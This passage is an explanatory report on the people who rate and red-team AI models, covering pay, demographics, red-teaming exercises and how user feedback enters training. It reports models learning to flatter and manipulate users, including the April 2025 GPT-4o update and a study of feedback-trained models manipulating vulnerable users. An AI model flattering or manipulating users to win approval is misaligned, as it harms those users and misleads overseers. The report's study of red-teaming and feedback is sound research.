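Platforms can pay very different amounts for the same kind of work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise for jobs open to US residents. The job board's own count on December 4, 2026 found 3,988 vacancies that stated an hourly rate. In the typical category, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the ratio was 12.5, with $300 at one company and $24 at another. That category combines three professions and probably many levels of seniority, so some of the gap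 must reflect differences between the jobs.

These comparisons leave out most of the outsourced work in lower-income countries, for which recent figures are scarce. In the best-known case, Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, hired by the outsourcing firm Sama to label abusive text for OpenAI, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The advertised rate for a civil rights attorney in 2026 is at least 200 times that. This ratio is only a rough measure of the gap between the two ends of the market, because it compares take-home pay with an advertised maximum from several years later.

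Paying more for experts may give a model better legal or medical knowledge, but it also makes it expensive to consult many people on each question. One hour with an attorney who charges $400 an hour costs as much as 20 hours of work from people who earn $20 an hour. Their work might be useless for checking a legal argument, but a developer could learn more from them about whether ordinary people find the explanation clear.

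### What do developers disclose?

OpenAI and DeepMind published demographic tables of their raters in research papers about early systems. Nothing as detailed seems to exist for the leading commercial models of 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, describes what the company's raters do but doesn't disclose how many there are, where they live or how much of the data each supplies.

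*Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), a paper on the choices behind RLHF, already noted that OpenAI disclosed few details about its feedback, and it relied on the InstructGPT paper to describe the early process. It also argued that the range of people giving feedback had widened greatly once ChatGPT users in 193 countries could do so. But the number of countries shows only who could give feedback, a much larger group than those who did.

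Intermediaries make disclosure harder. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". A worker like her cannot tell the public which product they helped to shape. The developer may know the vendor's selection criteria but little about the individual raters. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a list of the specialists they are hiring could reveal what they plan to build next. But a headcount, a breakdown by country and the share of data from the busiest raters would reveal little about those plans.

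Academic papers also have gaps in what they report about raters. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the researchers state that they did not collect their raters' demographics. They instead cite a 2018 study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which found that 75% of workers were in the US and 16% in India. Those figures cover the whole marketplace, so they don't show who accepted this task or who did most of the work on it. The fullest records now tend to come from datasets, such as PRISM, that researchers built to study differences between people.

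### Do unrepresentative raters judge differently?

The published figures are good evidence that these pools did not resemble the general public, but not that other people would have chosen different answers. To test that, researchers need to give the same items to people from different groups and compare their choices.

Sometimes different demographic groups give similar feedback. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 550 raters and had ten of them judge each everyday scenario by choosing the better of two actions. Across about 23,000 judgments, every demographic group the researchers recorded chose actions expressing a given trait at a similar rate. A pool of only young men might therefore have produced much the same average rates as a balanced one.

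However, an average can hide disagreement. Two groups that each choose the more assertive action in half of the scenarios have identical rates, even if one favors assertiveness at work and the other at home. The result also applies only to the characteristics the researchers recorded and the kinds of scenario they used. People who agree on how to treat a colleague may still disagree about religion or politics.

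Even a real difference between groups of raters might not reach the finished model. It could be too small to affect the reward model, or later training could remove it. InstructGPT's second group of raters had preferences similar to the first group's, but this does not settle the question because both groups came from the same firms. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way and on the same questions, but with judgments from different groups, and compare their behavior.

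## Who looks for a model's failures, and does pay matter?

Raters judge answers to other people's questions, but red-teamers also choose the questions, so the choice of red-teamers affects which failures a developer hears about. If nobody on a red team thinks to ask about a rumor in a regional election, for example, the developer may not learn how its model responds to one until users ask.

Red-teamers are mainly employees, crowdworkers paid per task or per hour, specialists whom a company consults about a particular risk, people competing for prizes, and volunteers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) lists much the same groups and warns that red-teamers' identities and workplaces may subtly influence AI systems. Besides pay, the groups differ in how much time they have, which versions of a model they can access, and whether anyone acts on what they find.

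### Employees

Large developers keep permanent red teams. Microsoft's has tested more than 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe that employees usually have secure jobs and understand how models work. But they may find it hard to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public.

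An employee can report a failure directly to the people who build the model, although those people may not welcome it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Ten of the 13 who gave a team size worked in teams of ten or fewer. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another team consisted of four part-time interns.

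Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, when fixing a basic flaw is expensive and can delay the launch. One recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the team should let the defenders win. Another said that when the team exposed a serious weakness, leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Some teams also had little say in what to look for. At a social media company, four colleagues each checked whether a model would produce words from an assigned list.

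More than half of the 17 interviewees had under a year's experience, and the sample is too small to establish how common such pressure is. Still, their accounts show that a company can leave a serious failure unfixed even after an employee with good access finds it.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Crowdworkers usually see less of a model than employees do, but their judgments can enter training more directly. Anthropic's early assistant, which Bai and colleagues described, learned partly from a separate red-teaming task. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes that task in full.

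The researchers recruited 324 US workers, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Each worker chatted with a model, tried to make it behave badly, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task and could complete at least two tasks an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

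Together they made 38,961 attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of these, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The effective number of red-teamers was therefore at most about 77. At the Mechanical Turk rates, an average member of the busiest 50 would have earned around $1,000 for about 60 hours of work, so no one needed a large financial incentive to become a main contributor.

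Of the 115 people who answered a demographic survey, 52% were women and 47% were men. None were under 25, whereas most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35. About 65% had a degree, twice the national share that Ganguli and colleagues cite, and about 80% were white. Only one person chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The published table records one answer per person and lists this option alongside the racial categories, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White" instead.

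The survey covers about a third of the workers, and nobody can tell how many of the busiest 50 answered it. Because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, the researchers also could not check whether people from different groups attacked the model differently or with different success.

Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model on the workers' own choices between pairs of replies, so that it could predict which reply the workers would find less harmful. The choices came from attacks on the researchers' largest prompted model, which received 17,739 of all the attacks.

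Anthropic used the resulting scores in two ways. In the first, a model wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two scored as least harmful. In the second, the researchers used RLHF to train a model to produce replies with high scores. Models using the first method were the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive. With the second method, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones.

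People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the scale the original worker had used. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.32 for all four people, and 0.55 when the researchers left out the original worker and reduced the ratings to success or failure. A different set of busy workers might therefore have trained the model on a somewhat different standard of harm.

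How workers were paid also affected their work. Some reused a template and changed only a few words each time, which let them finish more tasks with little thought. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to Mechanical Turk's incentive to complete tasks quickly. Hourly pay removes that incentive, although it gives people less reason to hurry at all.

The crowdworkers also missed things. The model had learned from some computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code. Some workers who asked for dangerous technical instructions may not have known enough to judge whether the answers would work. When Anthropic staff tested the models informally, they found a type of successful attack that was absent from the dataset. Staff knew the models far better than the crowdworkers did, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

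### Specialists

Developers bring in specialists to fill such gaps. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, which handles abuse and harmful content on online platforms. A highly expert group can therefore still come from a narrow range of professions.

Specialists who look for a model's failures do not always earn much. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies often compensate outside experts with reputation, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money, while platforms advertise hundreds of dollars an hour for some expert raters. Working without pay from the company favors people whose employer already pays them, or who expect the connection to help their career.

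*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the DEF CON hacking conference. Specialist teams generally had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds did, and sometimes received versions of a model without its safeguards. Anthropic still gave outside evaluators such versions in 2026. The review also found that developers usually disclosed the cost of crowds but not of experts, so their value for money is hard to compare.

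Specialists usually influence a model through the developer's staff. When a chemist reports a dangerous answer, employees have to decide whether it is really dangerous, and then whether to retrain the model, add a filter or leave it alone. The public rarely sees those decisions. In three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, nobody published even examples of the harmful behavior.

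### Prize and bounty hunters

In a competition, the organizer pays for results, and participants risk earning nothing. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded.

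That works out at less than 10 cents an attempt, or about $2.77 for each success. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation whether or not they succeeded, and they reported success about 35% of the time, so each success cost roughly $4 to $5. The two exercises counted attempts and successes differently and used models three years apart, so the comparison is rough. But the figures help explain why competitions appeal to organizers, whose prize budget stays the same however many hours people put in.

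Participants have to weigh a small chance of a prize against those hours. People who are confident in their skill, enjoy the challenge or want a reputation in security are the most likely to take part. Someone who needs a set amount of money by the end of the week is better off with crowdwork, even at a low rate.

Many people who sign up to look for a model's failures do little or nothing. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that the security platforms HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. Nearly all of the active participants completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final and hardest one. That is about 74 people, or one in seven of those who registered.

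Bounties can also pay for each useful report instead of rewarding only the top of a leaderboard. At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 participants examined OLMo, an open language model, for behavior outside what its documentation described. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), they prepared 200 reports and received $7,400 of an available $10,000, an average of $37 a report, or about $15 a participant. With rewards this small, most participants must have had some other reason to come.

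A judge has to review a bounty report before it can affect the model, and in a competition the report also goes through the organizer. Gray Swan kept the models' names secret during its contest, so participants could not report a failure directly to the developer. Whether such attacks end up in training depends on what the organizer passes on and what the developer does with it.

### Volunteers at DEF CON in 2023

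The best-known volunteer exercise took place at the same conference a year earlier. Over two and a half days in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested models from eight organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organizers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%, although the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%.

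Participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops and could attempt any of 21 challenges, such as making a model state false information about a political event. They received no pay, but the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Contributions appear to have been fairly widely spread, since those three people supplied 58 of the accepted submissions, or about 2%. The time limit and the queue of roughly 2,500 people on the first day probably made it harder for a few enthusiasts to dominate the way they could on Mechanical Turk.

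A hacking conference does not attract a cross-section of the public, so the organizers brought in people who would not otherwise have come. Their press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, mentions 220 community college students and others from 18 states, about a tenth of all participants. A nonprofit called Black Tech Street also brought more than 60 Black and brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. SeedAI, one of the organizers, paid for the students' flights, so widening the group cost money even though nobody earned a wage.

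The organizers designed the challenges with the AI companies, the White House and civil society groups, and independent judges awarded the points, so the volunteers did not decide what counted as a failure. They could, however, choose which challenges to attempt. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias.

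ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions meant to show a model making a mathematical error, compared with 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights violations. These rates do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants submitted only conversations in which they thought they had succeeded.

It is unclear how much the exercise changed the models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the executive summary of the organizers' later report, which presents the conversations as a dataset that companies can use as a benchmark. The records did not identify which company's model produced each answer. Developers could still train on the examples, but outsiders could not easily use them to check whether a particular company had fixed its model's failures.

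*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology that any adult living in the US could join online. It enrolled 457 people, and the organizers chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Selection by score can leave the later work to a small and unusually skilled group, even when entry is open.

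Another 2024 exercise, in Singapore, tested for bias in nine countries and languages. Existing red-teaming had focused mostly on the West, according to the University of Tokyo's event report, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). Google researchers also aimed to look beyond the West when they opened a round of their image-generation challenge to communities in Sub-Saharan Africa. The project looks for rare safety problems that standard tests may overlook (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, 2024).

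### What the work does to people

Red-teamers have to imagine what a malicious person would want, act the part, and document the result. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this repeated role-play creates mental health needs of its own, and that employers should treat them as a workplace safety issue.

In 2022, Anthropic warned workers about the content, encouraged breaks, and told them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. It also surveyed the Upwork workers who reviewed other people's attacks. Across 49 responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the survey was optional, and the reviewers were a select group who had daily contact with the researchers and could skip disturbing conversations. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about how the more than 300 people who wrote the attacks felt.

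Red-teaming can be much more distressing when it concerns the red-teamer's own identity. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Employers and others often regard people from these universities as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant received $38 for a session of at least two hours, which included 45 minutes of trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice.

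Distress and negative feelings rose sharply over the 45 minutes, and participants' regard for their own group fell. Five people had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future would go badly. Yet self-esteem did not change significantly, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. Many felt they were protecting others. The researchers had excluded applicants with certain signs of trauma, so a less careful project might do more harm. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether outsiders would have found the same task easier.

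Letting people avoid upsetting topics protects them, but, as with rating, a project can lose the people who know those topics best. A company that lets testers choose their topics may need to look for those that hardly anyone chose and find willing, well-supported people to test them.

The interviewees in China described little formal support. One said the company offered some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another, a woman at an e-commerce company, said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague had complained that the work affected his sex life, and a manager said it could harm men's health. Ren and colleagues report that managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

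That account comes mainly from one person, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. It is reasonable evidence that one company divided the work this way, but not that the practice is common. If it is common, the people who judge sexual content do so partly because managers took men's discomfort more seriously than women's, and their willingness to stay is weak evidence that the work doesn't harm them.

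### Do volunteers find different harms?

Supporters of public exercises often argue that they uncover problems professional teams miss. According to ITPro Today, Rumman Chowdhury, an organizer of the 2023 event, argued that such events capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. That is plausible, but her claim is about who takes part rather than whether they are paid, and a company could also pay a diverse group.

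To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to give similar people the same model, time and instructions, and vary only the pay. None of the exercises described above did this, and when the pay differed, almost everything else differed too.

| | Reward | Time | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees interviewed in China | Mostly wages or salaries | Ongoing work | Often up to managers, clients or regulators |
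| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | $7.50–9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | As many tasks as a worker chose to take on | Up to each worker |
| Specialists for GPT-4, 2023 | Often reputation, contacts or free use | Fairly open-ended | Started from risks that OpenAI thought most serious |
| Gray Swan's contestants, 2025 | Chance of a share of $171,800 | About a month | 44 actions on a fixed list |
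| DEF CON volunteers, 2023 | None, apart from three prizes | 50 minutes | 21 set challenges |

Anthropic's paid crowdworkers and the DEF CON volunteers concentrated on different failures, but it would be misleading to attribute this to pay, because they were given different tasks. Anthropic asked for obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements, and discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects in a sample of the attacks. The DEF CON organizers put credit cards and mathematics on their list of challenges, and the challenges about a hidden credit card number and bad mathematics attracted the most conversations.

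Instructions can change the results even when the attacker stays the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them into 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. The researchers did not test incentives, and people may respond to instructions differently from an AI model. Still, the result suggests that not every difference between two exercises is due to the participants.

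The 2024 review of red-teaming by Feffer and colleagues found that crowds tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, whether they were paid or volunteered at a live event. Experts and members of AI companies and academic communities chose different risks and explored them in more depth. Paid and volunteer crowds behaved similarly, which is indirect evidence that time limits and expertise may matter more than pay. But the review covers only six exercises, and the experts had better access as well as more time.

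The evidence that personal background matters is somewhat better. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Their own participants also based attacks on experience. One, a private tutor, built a scenario around parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. All 20 received payment, so people don't have to be volunteers to draw on such knowledge. But Kim and colleagues did not have outsiders attempt the same task, and some outsiders might have thought of similar scenarios.

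Pay could affect the harms people find by changing who signs up and how the same person behaves. An experiment could separate these effects by advertising a red-teaming session to some people as paid and to others as unpaid, then surprising a random half of the unpaid volunteers with the same fee before they start. Comparing the volunteers who get the fee with those who don't would show how money changes behavior. Comparing the volunteers who get the fee with the people who signed up for pay would show how money changes who comes, since both groups would earn the same amount for the same work.

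## Which users are heard?

Companies have to recruit raters and red-teamers, but anyone who uses a chatbot can react to its answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand had pressed a feedback button, that would have been 500,000 people, far more than in any paid pool described above. Whether that group is representative depends on who presses the button and which reactions the company uses.

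### How a reaction becomes training data

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on **ratings**, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart reactions that people can give to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They labeled answers with a heart 1 and all others 0, then trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the chance of a heart. A random million would have included about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. An answer that a user found useful but gave no heart was still labeled 0, the same as one the user hated.

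Meta combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7% and a larger weight increased them by 28%, but the larger weight also reduced helpfulness more. Some models learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the chatbot for these purposes supplied many of the examples of a good answer.

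**Votes** are closer to paid rating, because a ChatGPT user who picks one of two answers produces the same kind of record as a rater comparing them. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody checks whether they choose carefully.

**Follow-up messages** require more interpretation. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets a long one and replies "shorter, please". *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to label the reply as dissatisfaction, and the long summary becomes the rejected answer. GPT-4 then describes what the user seems to want, and a model writes a new answer to fit that description, which becomes the preferred one. The user never sees the new answer, so the preference is partly GPT-4's guess.

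Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI trained reward models partly on users' reports of false statements by ChatGPT, which helped GPT-4 make fewer such statements than GPT-3.5.

### How many users respond?

Two measurements of explicit feedback seem to conflict. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 84.2% said they had given feedback through the interface. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

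Much of the difference arises because one figure is a share of people and the other is a share of turns. The developers averaged 97 turns each, so if 84.2% of them had rated exactly one answer, only about 0.9% of turns would have been rated. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 developers, or 32%, rated anything in those nine weeks.

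The two populations also differed. Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted to hear from people who had given feedback, so they advertised on AI forums and screened paid participants with questions about chatbot use and feedback. Their 84.2% is therefore not an estimate for ChatGPT users in general. The developers were using an internal tool at work, where stopping to rate an answer interrupts the task.

Self-reports are probably too high as well. Of the survey respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53.3% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. At Google, only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Novelty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although ChatGPT was new in May 2023 and its early users may have been unusually keen.

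Small differences in effort still affect who responds. In the survey, 76.0% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29.0% had written a comment. Daily users were somewhat more likely to give a thumbs rating, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write comments. Among the 78 respondents who reported giving no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could.

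Under the participation rule, users who expect no benefit from giving feedback won't give it, even if it takes only a click. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay users and staff, found that feedback tools often had no stated benefit to the user. For some, the only stated benefit was helping to improve the model, which mainly benefits the company.

Implicit feedback doesn't require an extra step from users. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' messages and found sentiment in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings.

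Shi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. Of its 148,715 multi-turn conversations, 13,582 contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained signs of satisfaction. Together these make up about 12.8% of the conversations, or a little less if some contained both.

The rate of user feedback depends heavily on how feedback is defined. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. By that definition, more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations contained feedback.

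Follow-up messages let a company learn from people who never use the feedback buttons. But they overrepresent users who persist, because someone who gives up after one bad answer leaves no follow-up to analyze. About a third of the conversations at Google consisted of a single request.

### Noise or information?

People who rate answers tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this pattern and found that the plain average of ratings missed a system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed good estimates of how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. A company would have to find out what users who don't rate answers think to get those estimates.

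Praise can also be a poor guide to what is good for people. Liu and colleagues found that requests were slightly more toxic than average when users praised the answer. In examples they read, users praised models for going along with improper requests.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or scripting someone's romantic messages. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The users may have wanted this help at the time, but the study also found people who sent messages Claude had drafted and later expressed regret.

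Training on such ratings can make the problem worse. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that training on user feedback reliably led models to manipulate the users most vulnerable to it. Letting outside raters veto users' feedback helped in some settings but made the manipulation harder to detect in others.

Complaints look more useful because they can identify a specific fault. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers using users' complaints about them, then trained small models on the results. They trained other models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the complaints. Using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. This may be because a model trained to guess at unstated wishes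 follows clear instructions less closely.

However, AI models did the scoring, and they may miss what a user noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without. A larger model resolved 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a smaller one resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

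These figures need some caution because a model that hasn't seen a complaint has no information about what the user wanted, and the automatic check for whether a revision resolved the problem matched human judgment poorly on real conversations. The stronger evidence comes from 2,000 answers in which the researchers planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect, and on which the check matched human judgment well. Simulated feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, but the judge still chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when the other revision had failed.

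User feedback can therefore contain information that an AI judge misses, and the disappointing results from 2025 may partly reflect poor judging. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback, so their experiment did not test whether one user's correction improves answers to other people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

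The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. The account does not compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

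The update was trained partly to earn good ratings, and ratings also helped it pass its final test. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage all seemed encouraging. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the users' response.

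The episode complicates the case for listening to more people. A few experienced testers who spent a long time with the model noticed something that the larger group's ratings did not reveal. The testers could compare the model's behavior with a written standard, whereas each user saw only their own conversations and may have enjoyed it when the model agreed with them.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, and in some cases an opt-in trial before release. Its first statement had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not reject thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful. The opt-in trial lets more people comment before a launch,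 but they will be people already interested in giving feedback.

### Who votes in public comparisons?

Companies rarely reveal who rates answers in their products, but public comparison sites offer some clues. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to produce a widely cited ranking, so developers have a reason to please the voters.

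*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. It included only votes on models that did not change during that period.

| Language of the request | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 716,620 | 56.8% |
| Chinese | 132,682 | 10.5% |
| Russian | 113,583 | 9.0% |
| German | 35,544 | 2.8% |
| Korean | 31,229 | 2.5% |
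| Japanese | 25,218 | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 21,987 | 1.7% |
| Unidentified | 69,549 | 5.5% |
| All others | 114,555 | 9.1% |

English received almost 33 times as many votes as Spanish. Russian received about five times as many votes as Spanish, although Spanish has roughly twice as many speakers. No other identified language reached 20,000 votes, so Hindi, Arabic and Portuguese each had less than 1.6% of the total. These figures count votes by the language of the request, and many people write to chatbots in English as a second language, so they don't show where voters live. The mix of languages may also have changed since 2024.

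Votes were also concentrated among individuals. The most active 1% of voter identifiers, which are based on network addresses, accounted for 22% of the votes. The share on Community Notes was similar. Experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* show that even one persistent user can lastingly change the behavior of a model trained on users' votes.

When people vote also matters. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters Chen and colleagues tracked over time, which suggests that individuals became harder to please. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. A thumbs-down from 2023 may therefore reflect a different standard from one in 2024, while choices between two answers seem more comparable over time. A company that pools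 several years of ratings is partly judging today's answers by its earlier users' standards.

### Who has no channel?

Only people who use a chatbot can rate it. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that this excludes people a model affects who don't use it. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called a third person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The user could reward that answer with a thumbs-up, but the person it described had no way to object and probably never knew about it. A job applicant whom an employer rejects on a model's advice is in a similar position.

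People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in the first few weeks were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks. The correlation was weak (0.15), and many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool. But if unhappy users leave more often, the remaining feedback will increasingly come from people who like the model.

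Other users give feedback that never reaches training. Companies commonly let people opt out of having their conversations used, and often exclude business customers by default. These choices protect privacy, but they may also give cautious people and whole workplaces less influence.

As with paid raters, quality filters can exclude people whose opinions are merely unusual. Cai and Li propose a way to find inattentive voters by showing answers from a stronger model, A, and a weaker one, B. In their formula, the probability that a user picks A is

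1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

where p is the share of people who prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 70% of people prefer A, a fully attentive user should pick it 70% of the time, and someone who chooses at random will pick it 50% of the time. The developer estimates η from each user's history and trains only on votes from people above a chosen level. But a careful user who really does like B's answers half the time looks the same as someone choosing at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account when preferences differ, which would help only if the developer could identify the right groups.

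Written feedback has a similar problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only English conversations and had a model discard feedback that should not apply to everyone who asks the same question, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The filter removed about 52% of the feedback. It makes sense not to give everyone vegan recipes, but such a rule tends to remove feedback about minority needs, because a need that most people share is more likely to pass as general.

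Groups of users have no feedback channel of their own. ChatGPT's buttons collect one person's reaction to one answer, and Cooper and Zafiroglu found that users could not discuss their feedback with one another or revise it later. Among people who had written comments, concern about social or ethical issues was the least common of the listed motives. A patients' association that notices a pattern of bad medical advice can't report the pattern with a thumbs-down, so it has to write to the company or go to the press.

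## How does a skew among raters become a skew in the model?

People who label more have more influence on training. If their preferences differ from everyone else's, the training data will contain the wrong mix of preferences, and later steps can turn a modest error in that mix into a large one in the model's behavior.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to their brother. Answer A makes a recommendation. Answer B lists things to consider and leaves the decision to them. In the whole population, 40% of people prefer A and 60% prefer B.

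### From labels to a score

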